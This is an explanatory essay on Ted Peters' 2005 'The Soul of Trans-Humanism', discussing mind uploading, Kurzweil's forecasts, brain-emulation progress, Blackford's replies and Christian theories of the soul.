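# Ted Peters' "The Soul of Trans-Humanism" and his critique of mind uploading

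## The essay, its author and the promise of uploading

*The Soul of Trans-Humanism* (2005) is an essay by Ted Peters, an American Lutheran theologian, on how Christians should think about the human soul when some technologists hope to move minds into computers. It appeared on pages 381 to 395 of the winter 2005 issue of *Dialog*, a theology journal. The technologists belong to transhumanism, or H+, a movement to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Campbell and Walker (2005), in *Religion and Transhumanism*, defined transhumanism more broadly as the view that people should use technology to remake human nature, or should at least be free to do so.

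Mind uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, goes further than most transhumanist proposals. It would transfer a person's mind to a computer by scanning the brain and running a working model of it. Peters usually calls the result cybernetic immortality, meaning unending life as an uploaded mind. Other writers call it digital immortality.

Peters asked how theologians should think about the soul in response to challenges from neuroscientists, who were putting new emphasis on the identity of mind and brain, and transhumanists, who were proposing to improve on human nature. If thinking is something a brain does, it becomes hard to believe in a soul that goes on thinking after the brain has decayed. Transhumanists start from much the same premise but reach a nearly opposite conclusion, that engineers might build something else that thinks and so the person might outlive the brain. A theologian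 who had given up the immortal soul under pressure from neuroscience could now find engineers offering something rather like it.

Peters examines medical therapy, genetic enhancement and cybernetic immortality as three ways of improving human nature. He compares the assumptions behind them with Christian theories of the soul, which range from substance dualism, on which the soul can exist without a body, through emergent dualism and nonreductive physicalism to materialism. He concludes that theologians should think of the person in terms of relationships, and that the soul's relation to God determines resurrection.

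Uploading differs from a treatment like an antibiotic, which a dualist and a materialist can both take without disagreeing about what it does. Anyone who expects to survive uploading has to assume that whatever makes them who they are can pass from one material to another, which is already a view about what a soul is, or about what takes its place.

This account of the essay is based on its abstract, Peters' other writings and a March 2006 news report by Richard Cimino for *Religion Watch*, a publication on trends in religion. In that report, *Cyberimmortality and the future of the soul*, Cimino (2006) writes that Peters was sceptical about forecasts of artificial intelligence and thought that cognitive science posed the greater challenge to traditional religion.

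### Ted Peters

Peters works in systematic theology, the attempt to set out Christian belief as a connected whole. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), he has held posts at Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary and the Graduate Theological Union, both in Berkeley, since 1978. He edited *Dialog* from 1993 to 2007, so the essay appeared in a journal he ran. He also co-edits *Theology and Science*, the journal of Berkeley's Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences.

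The strongest influence on Peters is the German Lutheran Wolfhart Pannenberg, who argued that theologians should treat the resurrection of Jesus as an event in history. Peters wrote his 1973 doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago on Pannenberg and the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Twenty years later he edited and introduced a volume of Pannenberg's essays on science and faith, *Toward a Theology of Nature*.

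By 2005 he had also worked for more than a decade on two of the essay's three topics, both in biotechnology. From 1991 to 1995 he led a project on the theological questions that the Human Genome Initiative raised, with $450,000 from the US National Institutes of Health. He sat on the ethics board of the biotechnology company Geron from 1998 to 2002, and in 2005 he joined a working group on standards at the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, which funds stem cell research. His book *Playing God?*, on genetic determinism and human freedom, had reached a second edition.

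Peters did not oppose technology. In *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator*, an essay published in *Zygon* at about the same time as the *Dialog* issue, he argued that communities of faith have a positive responsibility to put science and technology to work for ends that God has appointed. He went further in *Ted Peters* (2020), a short profile for a transhumanist website, where he called himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" and applauded the movement for imagining a better future and working towards it. But he thought it unrealistic to believe that technology can overcome every human trouble, since sinful people may turn the same technology to destruction first. He might not have called himself a sympathizer in 2005, but the profile fits what he was writing in *Zygon* then.

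### How uploading would work

In reporting on the essay, Cimino named one transhumanist theorist, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil has said that his views agree with the movement's, but he dislikes the word "transhumanism" because he expects people to remain human as they pass beyond their biological limits. He set out his case for uploading in a 1999 book and returned to it at length in *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out in the same year as Peters' essay. Peters is therefore more likely to have had access to the 1999 book while he was writing.

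The case for uploading begins with a claim about what a mind is. The particles in a human body change all the time, yet nobody concludes that the person has gone. Kurzweil inferred in 1999 that there is a serious argument for identifying a person with a pattern, the arrangement that persists as the material changes. Peters starts from the same place in *Religious Transhumanism 11* (2023), a post on the religion website Patheos. He describes as a postulate the premise that the mind is a pattern of information attached to a biological substrate, the material that carries it. He rightly puts "allegedly" in front of this, because the premise is a philosophical claim that better scanners cannot establish, although the steps that follow it are engineering.

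The next step is to scan the brain in enough detail to capture what is particular to its owner. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, and that 10¹⁸ bits of memory would hold what mattered, or about 10,000 bits per connection. He proposed collecting the data with billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries and observe the neurons from close by. He expected the technology in the late 2020s.

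Kurzweil considered an objection from the biologist Gerald Edelman, who distinguished a capability from a description of that capability. A photograph of a woman, however sharp, is not the woman. Kurzweil agreed that a scan is only a description, but he replied that an upload is more than that, because a program that is inert on a disk acts and responds when it runs on a computer. The third step is therefore to run the pattern on other hardware, so that the modelled neurons affect one another and the outside world as the originals did. He estimated that this would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which he thought a thousand dollars would buy in the early 2030s. He called the end of that decade a conservative date for a successful upload.

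Kurzweil thought that a technician could in theory copy a brain without understanding it, but that in practice somebody would have to know which details matter, down to which molecules in the neurotransmitters are critical and whether their shape or only their overall level counts. His test of success was behavioural. An upload of Jane Smith passes if a human judge cannot tell it from her. Kurzweil knew that such a test would show that the copy is convincing, but not whether Jane Smith has survived. In 1999 he allowed that there were strong arguments on both sides of that question, chiefly because the original person might walk away from the scanner alive. In an imaginary conversation with a reader, he called the difficulty "a little glitch."

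He also proposed a gradual transfer, which seems to avoid the glitch because there is no moment at which an old Ray stops and a new Ray begins. People would replace ageing memory circuits first, then add implants for recognition and reasoning, until the nonbiological part did nearly all the thinking. By 2005 he regarded this as the more important form of uploading.

If all this worked, people could survive the death of their bodies. Kurzweil argued in 1999 that people had so far lasted only as long as their hardware. An uploaded person would be a "mind file," which its owner could move to a new computer the way people move their documents. "We will be software, not hardware," he wrote, and immortality would depend on "being sufficiently careful to make frequent backups." Anyone who failed to do so would have to load an old copy and repeat their recent past.

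The 2006 report needs a small correction. Cimino quotes Kurzweil as saying that our immortality "will no longer be dependent on the survival of our body." In the nearest sentence in the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that our mortality will no longer depend on "the computing circuitry." The original claim is broader because it frees the person from any single piece of hardware, whether a brain or a computer. It also leaves room for bodies, which Kurzweil wanted. He argued that so much human thought concerns the body's needs and desires that "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed." He listed upgraded, synthetic, nanoengineered and virtual bodies as candidates, and he repeated in 2005 that an uploaded mind would need a body.

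In his 2023 post, Peters describes cybernetic immortality as the survival of intelligence in disembodied form, first on silicon and then perhaps in the computer cloud. That is fair if "disembodied" means without the biological body one was born with, but it is too strong as a description of what Kurzweil hoped for. Kurzweil's uploads would have bodies, possibly several in succession, but would not depend on any particular one.

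Cimino set Peters' essay beside an article in *The Futurist* magazine by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who proposed an alternative to brain scanning. Bainbridge expected people to archive their memories, experiences and thoughts by computer, and he thought developers would eventually assemble these archives into an artificial intelligence. He called the outcome "cyberimmortality," a term close to Peters' own. His scheme shares the aim of uploading but is not uploading in the strict sense, because an archive holds only what a person managed to record, while a brain scan, if it worked, would also capture what the person never put into words.

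### Longer lives and other minds

People also confuse uploading with radical life extension, which aims to lengthen life greatly while keeping a biological body. Kurzweil added to the confusion by promoting both. His 2005 book surveys gene therapies, cell therapies and proposed repairs for ageing tissue at length. In one of his examples, researchers extended the life of *C. elegans*, a small worm, sixfold by modifying the genes that control its insulin and sex hormone levels. He wrote that this was equivalent to a human living five hundred years. A person who lived that long could still die in a house fire, whereas an uploaded person with a backup in another city could, in theory, survive one.

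In *H+ 2*, an earlier post in the same Patheos series, Peters distinguishes radical life extension, which he places "in the body," from cybernetic immortality, which he places "out of the body." *The Desire to Upload* (2023), a Boston University doctoral dissertation, similarly distinguishes a biological approach, which aims to reduce the effects of ageing, from a cybernetic one. The 2005 abstract does not use the term "radical life extension", and the options it gives that keep the body are medical therapy and genetic enhancement. The first title on Peters' CV to use the term is an afterword from 2009, though he may well have used it in print before.

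Uploading is also easy to confuse with building an artificial intelligence that reasons as well as a human being but copies no one in particular. Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second and 10¹³ bits of memory would be enough for human-level intelligence, but that an upload would need a thousand times the computation and a hundred thousand times the memory. An upload needs more because it has to preserve the details of one person's brain, while a general intelligence can use any design that performs as well.

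In Kurzweil's timetable, artificial intelligence that simulates the human brain is a stage on the way to uploading. He expected that by 2029 such a simulation would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation. In his view, that success would confirm that scientists had understood how the brain operates, and uploading would follow about a decade later. A machine that reached the same level by methods unlike the brain's would give us much less evidence about whether a mind can be uploaded.

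### The "post-human soul"

Peters returned to the subject a year later in *Anticipating Omega* (Peters, 2006), a book on science, faith and the ultimate future. Two consecutive chapters, "The Post-Human Soul, Part One" and "Part Two," take up forty-eight pages (106–153), compared with the essay's fifteen. A notice from the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences describes the book as a collection of essays and mentions its analysis of transhumanism, so it likely draws on some earlier work. However, Peters notes on his CV when other pieces of his have been republished, and he lists no republication of "The Soul of Trans-Humanism." The best guess is that he expanded the essay for the book, but the dates, titles and page counts are thin evidence, and they don't show how much of the 2005 text he kept or whether he changed his mind about any of it.

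Peters continued to write about transhumanism after the essay. He published an article in 2008 on whether technological progress can deliver a post-human future and a chapter in 2011 on whether transhumanists can leave sin behind. In 2022, he edited *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* with Arvin Gouw and Brian Patrick Green.

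## Whether technology can deliver it: Peters' doubts about forecasts and progress

According to Cimino's report, Peters doubted in 2005 that engineers would deliver cybernetic immortality, because forecasts about artificial intelligence had rarely come true and the brain was proving more complicated than researchers had supposed. By 2008 he was also arguing that more power and intelligence do not make people good, an objection that would stand even if the engineering worked.

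### Fifty years of forecasts

For the history of AI, Peters relied on Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian who had studied what the field had achieved since the 1950s. Cimino writes that her study showed researchers had still not reached their goals in the early twenty-first century, but he does not name the study. Her 2002 book *In Our Image* is a good candidate, because Peters quoted it to make a similar point in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019). In the book, Herzfeld wrote, "We do not yet have intelligent computers. We may never have them."

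This was a fair argument in 2005. Researchers had been promising intelligent machines for fifty years, so an outsider had good reason to discount the next promise, especially one with dates as exact as Kurzweil's. But missed deadlines mostly show that forecasters are bad at predicting dates. They can't show that nobody will ever build such machines, and the argument loses its force once the machines begin to work.

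AI agents have begun to do some freelance work as well as human professionals. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent originally scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model.

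Peters' own examples have also become dated. In 2019 he wrote that no computer could handle words whose meaning depends on context. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* (2026), a post on his Substack newsletter, he describes his son asking Anthropic's Claude about a licence plate for a new car that the family had named Toaster. Claude approved of "TOSTR" and called a toaster reference on that make of car "a fun mystery to solve." Peters reports his son's verdict that Claude is less clever than its reputation suggests. That may be true, but the exchange depends on the kind of context that Peters had said no computer could handle.

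This progress in AI gives limited support to Kurzweil's forecast of uploading, because he expected it to come through simulating a human brain. The systems that now complete freelance projects learned from enormous quantities of text and other data, not from brain scans, so their abilities are weak evidence about whether anyone can copy a particular person.

### Copying a particular brain

Cimino's report also quotes a sentence about neuroscience without naming its source. According to this sentence, current research suggests that the brain works in far more complicated ways than people first thought, and that neural networks "as we currently conceive" them may be unable to capture it. The quotation comes right after his remarks on Herzfeld, so it could be hers, by way of Peters, or Peters' own.

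The phrase "as we currently conceive" limits the claim to the neural networks of about 2005, so today's much larger networks do not refute it. They also do not settle the question it raises, because a network can match what a brain does without capturing how the brain does it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) bases its definitions on this difference. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Bainbridge's archives have the same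 weakness as the diary model.

One measure of progress toward emulation is the largest nervous system that researchers have mapped in full, which appears to be a male fruit fly's. Google made the map with the HHMI Janelia research campus and other partners, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it for Google in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reported in *The Fruit Fly Matrix Is Here* that the work took ten years and required 44 person-years of checking by hand.

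A working model of a brain needs more than a map of its neurons and their connections. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model built from an earlier fly map, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, the junctions between neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model drives a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae without playing back recorded movements. But the model has no rules by which its connections change with experience, so it cannot form memories, and neither could a person uploaded in the same way.

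Hobbyists soon made demonstrations in which the September map appeared to play video games. Xinzhiyuan reported that a graduate student working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put the map into *Minecraft* within two days of its publication. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find. He concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." The developer of one demonstration, in which a fly appears to play a rhythm game, admitted that he had overtrained it on a single track.

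By Kurzweil's figure of 10¹¹ neurons, a human brain has about 600,000 times as many as the fly map. At the same rate of checking by hand, a human map would take some 26 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, which comes to $10 trillion for a human brain, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. They also expect the data for even a small mammal's brain to reach exabytes. One exabyte is 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, or eight times the memory that Kurzweil allowed for a whole uploaded person. He was estimating the finished model, not the raw images, so this does not refute him, but it gives some idea of how much data researchers must collect before deciding what to discard.

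These sums don't account for continued improvement in methods. The first complete map of an animal's nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Software that traces neurons automatically has done much to lower the price, and another fall of the same proportion would bring a human map to about $60 billion, which a rich government could afford. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which may partly explain the slow progress.

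Money would not solve everything, though. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but little about the molecules that set the strength of each connection. To learn how neurons behave, researchers must record them in a living animal, and no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any species. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons of the cortex. Mapping the connections then requires a dead brain, which technicians slice into sections tens of nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues do not include Kurzweil's nanobots among the main methods they describe.

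Computing power is the part of Kurzweil's forecast that has held up best. Researchers have already run simulations close to the scale of a human brain, although with much simplified neurons. But they lack the data to make such a simulation resemble a particular person. They do not even know which details an emulation needs. The candidates include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. Kurzweil himself had said that somebody would need to know this in practice. Peters' doubt about the brain has therefore held up much better over the past twenty-one years than his doubt about forecasts, but only as a description of what researchers cannot yet do, since the evidence does not show that they never will.

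### Intelligence and sin

In June 2008 Peters published "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future" in *The Global Spiral*, an online magazine of the Metanexus Institute. He argued that transhumanist ideas of progress are naive because they overlook "the human proclivity to turn good into evil." He wrote that scientists in genetics and nanotechnology should continue their research while watching for destructive uses.

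Peters' doubts rest on a distinction between two kinds of future. *Futurum* grows step by step out of the present, while *adventus* is brought by God and could not have come from the present. In a talk called *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, probably from 2014 because it treats the film *Transcendence* as recent, Peters illustrated *futurum* with his father's work designing hood latches for General Motors. He illustrated *adventus* with the New Jerusalem of the Book of Revelation, where death and mourning are no more. He objects to neither, and in his *H+ 2* post on Patheos he even says that God's *adventus* makes human creativity possible. He thinks transhumanists go wrong when they expect the gradual progress of *futurum* to abolish death and wickedness.

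Peters' favourite evidence is the computer virus, which does its author little good and makes other people miserable. In the talk, he reported Kurzweil's answer that good programmers will have to stay ahead of bad ones. He replied that this amounts to admitting that human nature will not change.

By 2019 he had turned the point into a contrast between intelligence and love. He argued in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* that transhumanists treat intelligence as the highest value and expect more of it to save us. He compared them to the ancient Gnostics, who taught that people are lost through ignorance and redeemed by knowledge. Peters instead located the problem in the will, since people who know what is good can still choose evil. He thought a superintelligence would give them more opportunities for exploitation and violence. In his view, only love transforms people,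 and the will can be healed only by divine grace.

One can accept much of this without the theology. It applies especially to uploading, because Kurzweil's test of success is that nobody can tell the upload from the original. If Jane Smith is spiteful, her upload passes only if it is spiteful too. A technician who removed the spite would have improved Jane but made the copy less faithful.

But that example shows only that *intelligence* does not cure malice, and transhumanists have other tools in mind. After Peters' talk, an audience member suggested that malice is rooted in brain chemistry and that technology could eventually correct it. Peters replied that Socrates had hoped death would free him from the body's temptations, and asked whether Kurzweil was thinking of something similar. The questioner doubted that uploading would have that effect, so they never settled whether anyone could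 treat malice directly. Peters says that no technology can change the will. To establish that, he would also need an argument about moral enhancement, which his 2019 article does not supply.

### Russell Blackford's replies

Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and outspoken atheist, answered the 2008 essay twice. He posted the first reply, *Transhumanist theology* (2008), on his blog on 3 July, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published it. He thought Peters' article the best of six hostile pieces in that issue of *The Global Spiral*, but complained that Peters had confused transhumanism with ideas that transhumanists themselves dispute, such as uploading and inevitable progress. His longer second reply, *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, appeared on the Metanexus site, and its notes cite pages he consulted in November 2008.

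In the second reply, Blackford disputes the reasoning behind the word "naive." As he reconstructs it, Peters holds that transhumanists believe in *futurum*, that belief in *futurum* requires a doctrine of progress, and that any such doctrine is naive. Blackford rejects the second step because someone can believe that the future will grow out of the present by natural causes and still fear that it will be dreadful. He considers it a "trite truth" that people will sometimes use new technology spitefully, which transhumanists leave unstated because everyone knows it.

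He is right about the logic and mostly right about the movement. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the organisation Humanity+ says that transhumanism does not entail belief in inevitable progress or in a future free of dangers. Kurzweil's answer about viruses suggests that he too expects malice to continue. But in the IEET series *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), James Hughes described transhumanists as torn between faith in inevitable progress and awareness that technology may bring as many risks as benefits. Peters was wrong to treat naivety as a commitment of transhumanism, but he had noticed a real temptation among transhumanists.

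Blackford is less convincing on human nature. He points out that few people write computer viruses and that most of us regard those who do as pests. He adds that society would be impossible if people were as sinful as Peters implies. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that most people are destructive most of the time, but a poor one to the worry about powerful technology, because one virus can damage many computers, however decent their owners are.

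Peters overreached in the other direction. In his talk he endorsed an argument he learned from his teacher Langdon Gilkey, that every technological advance permits an *equal* advance in the power to destroy. He cited the two world wars, which show that destructive power grew terribly but not that it grew as much as the power to heal. Without that equality, the argument supports caution more than pessimism.

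The complaint about uploading succeeds as a defence of transhumanism. Blackford takes transhumanism's central idea to be that people should use technology, within limits, to enhance human capacities, and someone who thinks uploading is impossible can accept that. The 2005 essay may show a trace of the problem, since its abstract applies the word "trans-human" to cybernetic immortality but not to medical therapy or genetic enhancement. But the complaint does nothing to defend uploading itself. If Peters' arguments against cybernetic immortality are sound, they count against everyone who hopes for it, whether that is most transhumanists or only Kurzweil and a few admirers.

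### A sympathizer's caution

Blackford ended his first reply by advising Peters that he need not call himself a transhumanist but could be the movement's friend, and a friendly critic where necessary. Twelve years later, in the profile that also warned about sin, Peters called himself a "transhumanist sympathizer." There is no sign that Blackford persuaded him, and the two had never been far apart on policy. Peters had already told the audience at his talk that he doubted transhumanism could deliver utopia but hoped transhumanists would "give it their best shot," since the by-products might include useful therapies. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), he asked whether Christians might direct transhumanist zeal toward holy goals.

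Peters' sympathy has limits, as the debates he ran on Substack in 2026 show. The proposition was that society should support AI that enhances humanity and even produces a posthuman species. Herzfeld, whose survey of AI's failures Peters had cited in 2005, contributed an episode on whether Claude is conscious. In the ninth episode, the ethicist Carolina Sanz de la Fuente cautiously supported the proposition. She suggested that people might grant AI a different kind of dignity from that of humans, so that programmers and users would treat it more thoughtfully. She also wrote that humanity's deepest problems come from a lack of empathy and love, and that nobody should expect salvation from AI. She thus agreed with the main claim of Peters' 2019 article but reached the opposite conclusion about the proposition, which suggests that people can accept the claim and still disagree about what society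 should build.

Peters bases his answer on a distinction between two ideas of dignity. In the first, dignity is an excellence that some people have and others lack, so technology could in principle increase it. In the second, everyone has dignity from birth, whatever their abilities. Peters thinks Western commitments to equality and human rights depend on this second idea, and he fears that ordinary people would lose the protection it gives them in a world of enhanced beings with competing excellences. He is unwilling to risk that protection on "a transhumanist FanDuel bet," a reference to the American sports-betting company.

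In the same post he allows that the metaphysics behind innate dignity may be dying out, and he is open to changing his mind if we can be assured that human persons will not get lost in the future. He therefore argues from prudence that people would be risking something they already have on a promise that nobody can yet back. He does not claim to have shown that a posthuman future would be worse.

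## What the soul is, and whether it could be moved

Whether Jane Smith could survive uploading depends on what she was before it. Peters laid out the main answers in *Models of the Soul* (Peters, 2005), a guide for churchgoers dated 13 October 2005. There he defines the four theories that the abstract of his *Dialog* essay only lists. He does not discuss uploading in the guide, so the consequences drawn from each theory below are inferences, not his claims.

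### Four theories of the soul

Substance dualists believe that a person combines a physical body that dies with a spiritual soul that does not, and that our identity lies in the soul. As a boy, Peters pictured the soul as a "spiritual rubber ball" that bounced into the body at birth and out again at death. The philosopher René Descartes gave substance dualism its modern form in the seventeenth century. According to Counterbalance's *Neuroscience & the Soul*, an overview on a science-and-religion website, he divided created reality into extended substance, which covers all material things, and thinking substance, which covers human minds and angels.

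Dualism still has defenders. Jones and LaRock (2021), in *From Murphy's Christian Physicalism to Lowe's Dualism*, argue that neuroscientists have yet to explain why brain activity comes with any feeling. Information is public and abstract, and many materials can carry it, but the way a pain feels is private and concrete. They think a dualism adapted from the philosopher E. J. Lowe explains this better.

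A substance dualist has little reason to expect uploading to work. A scanner records the state of a brain, and if the soul is a separate thing, the recording does not include it, however detailed it is. The soul could in principle move to a computer, since it can exist without its body, but nothing in the procedure would move it there. God could move it, but the technicians' procedure would not be the cause.

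Emergent dualists agree that the soul is a distinct thing but think that the brain produces it. The American philosopher William Hasker, interviewed by Gregg Ten Elshof in *Life After Death* (2013), compared the soul to the field around an electromagnet, which is distinct from the metal but exists only because a current flows through it. Hasker added that a physicist had proved that a strong enough field could outlast its magnet, although no field in the universe is that strong. He thinks God could similarly keep a soul in existence after the brain stops and later give it a new body. Hasker takes the mind to be an individual that acts back on the brain, as Dilley (2003) explained in a review, so "property," the term Peters' guide uses for the emergent soul, is too weak.

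Hasker's comparison suggests that a simple scan and copy would not move the soul. Building a second magnet from a record of the first one's windings creates a second field and leaves the first where it was. Simulating the magnet gives accurate figures for a field but doesn't produce one. If souls are like fields, a program on ordinary chips might produce no soul, and hardware that did produce one would produce a new one. Kurzweil's gradual transfer might preserve the original soul, since an engineer who replaced a magnet's parts one at a time, without cutting the current, could perhaps keep the same field going if the new parts could support it.

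*Dualism and the Afterlife*, a reply to Hasker on a philosophy blog, objects more broadly that mental functions require neural activity, so nobody has a mental life after brain death, whichever kind of dualism is true. Hasker can accept that this is what normally happens and still say that God could do what the brain used to do. Evidence about brains can't rule out such a miracle, though it gives no reason to expect one.

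Nonreductive physicalists, according to Peters' guide, explain human capacities without a separate soul, but they deny that genetics and neuroscience can fully explain human behaviour. The view's best-known Christian defender is Nancey Murphy, a philosopher at Fuller Theological Seminary. In *Physicalism Without Reductionism* (1999), she argued that the faculties behind higher thought and emotion also account for our capacity for religious experience. In *Do Humans Have Souls?* (2013), she added that Scripture at least does not rule the view out and may be closer to it than to dualism. Jones and LaRock summarise her as denying that our neurons simply determine what we do, because reflection and culture reshape neural activity from above.

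Uploading looks more hopeful on this theory, because there is no separate soul for the scanner to leave behind. In a 2006 book Murphy located a person's identity less in the body as a material object than in what the body makes possible, such as memory, moral character and relationships, especially with God. An emulation might preserve much of that. But she also held that continuity of memory depends on continuity of the brain. Peters' guide sets a similar condition on the physicalists' behalf, that the people who rise are us only if some physical identity carries over along with identity of consciousness. He repeats it in a later Patheos post, *Nonreductive Physicalism. Soul 6*. An upload meets this condition only if running the same pattern on other hardware counts as physical identity, which a sceptic will deny.

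Materialists might seem the most likely supporters of uploading. Peters divides them into atheists, who expect brain research to explain the soul away, and Christians, who agree about the brain but expect God to raise the dead. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who supports uploading, imagined our grandchildren concluding that we died because we "could not really accept the fact that we were physical machines."

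The philosopher Eric Olson starts from much the same premise and rejects uploading. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, he argues that if we are material things, moving us means moving matter, and a material thing such as a shoe cannot be sent by telegraph. A material thing can replace all its parts over time, as a human body does, but not all at once, and in the usual kind of uploading none of the original matter reaches the computer. The scan may leave the brain intact or scatter its atoms, but it does not turn the brain into information.

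Lynne Rudder Baker, a Christian materialist, offers a way around this problem. In *A Materialist Model of Christian Resurrection*, Baker (2017) admits that she does not know what happens when we die, though she trusts that death is not the end. Her general view, as Olson describes it, is that an organism constitutes a person in the way that a lump of clay constitutes a statue. She also thinks that persons can survive without material continuity and that machines could be conscious, so a computer could in principle come to constitute someone an animal once constituted. Olson objects that Baker asserts this possibility without explaining it. His objection is fair, but his own principle draws much of its appeal from examples such as stones and shoes, which have no memories to preserve.

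Materialism is usually defined as the view that a person is nothing more than matter and its workings. This definition obscures the disagreement between Olson, who thinks survival depends on the matter, and Hayworth, who thinks it depends on the workings.

### What neuroscience threatens

According to Cimino, Peters thought neuroscience might destroy the immortal soul that Christians had linked to human reasoning. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas attributed understanding, judgement and moral choice to a rational soul. Neuroscientists have since found that injuries to particular parts of the brain can take such abilities away. Counterbalance describes Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through the skull. He had been temperate and shrewd, but he became fitful and profane, and his friends said that "Gage was no longer Gage." If an immaterial soul did his moral reasoning,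 it is strange that a brain injury impaired it.

A dualist can answer that the brain is the soul's instrument, and that even a good violinist sounds terrible on a broken violin. Peters says in the guide that science alone has not disproved substance dualism. His objections are mainly theological. If the soul is the reasoning mind, a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease would seem to have lost hers. And if the soul is immortal by nature, it survives death without God's help, whereas Peters believes death is total and only God can reverse it.

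Neuroscience could therefore rule out the reasoning soul without undermining what Peters hopes for. He points out that Christians affirm the resurrection of the body in their creeds, which do not contain the words "immortal soul". In 2005 he could also say that theologians had increasingly abandoned substance dualism for other reasons. Metanexus' *Brain, Mind, Soul, and Spirit* gives Murphy and Philip Clayton as examples of this trend. Peters had defended the trend himself in an earlier essay on the embodied soul, which Counterbalance summarises.

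This reassurance suits Christians less well if they expect to be with God on the day they die, because they have more to lose than Peters does. Peters concedes that Augustine, Aquinas, Luther and Calvin were all substance dualists. The Catholic Church made the soul's survival between death and resurrection official doctrine in 1513, and in 1542 Calvin published a defence of the view that the soul is conscious during that interval.

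### The relational soul

The essay concludes that theologians should think of the person relationally, an idea that is easier to understand alongside the guide. In the guide, Peters prefers an old model called trichotomy, which divides the person into body, soul and spirit. He uses "soul" for the centre of a person and "spirit" for the relationships that join her to other people and to God. He does not want Christians to treat the three as separate substances, and he admits that the borders between them are messy.

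Peters thinks relationships help make us who we are. His example is a good friend who looks you in the eye and asks how it is with your soul. When someone treats you as a person with a centre, you become more like one. We depend even more on our relationship with God, who loves us before we can love anything. Our essence, Peters writes, is "determined by our relationship to the God who calls us into being," and we don't earn that relationship through any ability. The woman with Alzheimer's has not lost her soul, because God remembers her even though she may forget God.

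If Jane is a pattern of information, as Kurzweil holds, dementia gradually destroys her, and a backup from before the illness would hold more of Jane than the woman in the hospital bed does. For Peters, God's relationship with Jane makes her who she is, so the woman in the bed is as fully Jane as ever. The backup might restore her memories, which would be worth a great deal, but she would not have lost her soul.

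Peters bases identity on God's relationship with a person, but he also cares a lot about the body. These positions are consistent because the relationship explains why Jane will live again, while the body is part of what she will be when she does. Neither body nor soul survives death by its own power, so God must raise the whole person, in what St Paul called a "spiritual body." The relationship alone does not seem to require a body, which is the weak point in his view. Peters takes that requirement from the biblical accounts of creation and Easter, and a reader who doubts them would need another reason to accept it.

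### Has the detachable soul come back?

By 2023 Peters was comparing uploading directly with the soul that many theologians had given up. He writes on Patheos that cybernetic immortality "looks a lot like" the undying soul that Descartes and earlier religious thinkers believed in. Like that soul, the uploaded mind holds a person's memory and character, leaves the body and carries on without it. Two of his interviewees go further. Herzfeld, in *Religious Transhumanism 15. Lutheran?*, says much of transhumanism holds a "neo-Cartesian belief" that the soul can be separated from the body. Jamie Fowler, a Lutheran theologian and former genetics researcher, calls the transhumanist view of the body dualistic and expects an upload to carry only "a shadowy imprint" of someone's thoughts and habits.

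Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, trace the problem to what transhumanists believe about information. Believing that a person survives when all the matter changes and only the information remains means regarding the matter as incidental. Burdett and Leung compare this to the Gnostic belief in divine sparks trapped in bodies. They argue that transhumanists deny the supernatural but treat the "infosphere," the realm of information, as a supernatural place opposed to the natural world. They propose instead that information belongs to the natural world and gives it meaning and purpose, which is closer to Aquinas's view that the soul is the form of the body.

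They admit in a note that the infosphere would be natural by Aquinas' standards, since people could reach it without divine grace. This weakens the charge. "Supernatural" then describes some transhumanists' reverence for information better than their view of what information is.

Believers in uploading can also reply that a Cartesian soul can exist with no matter at all, while a pattern always needs something physical to carry it. *Moby-Dick* can pass from paper to a screen, but the novel would be gone if every copy burned and everyone who knew it by heart died. A person can believe this, and believe in uploading, without being a dualist. The reply doesn't refute Peters' "looks a lot like", which claims only a resemblance. "Neo-Cartesian" is still accurate only if it means that a person could leave one body for another carrier.

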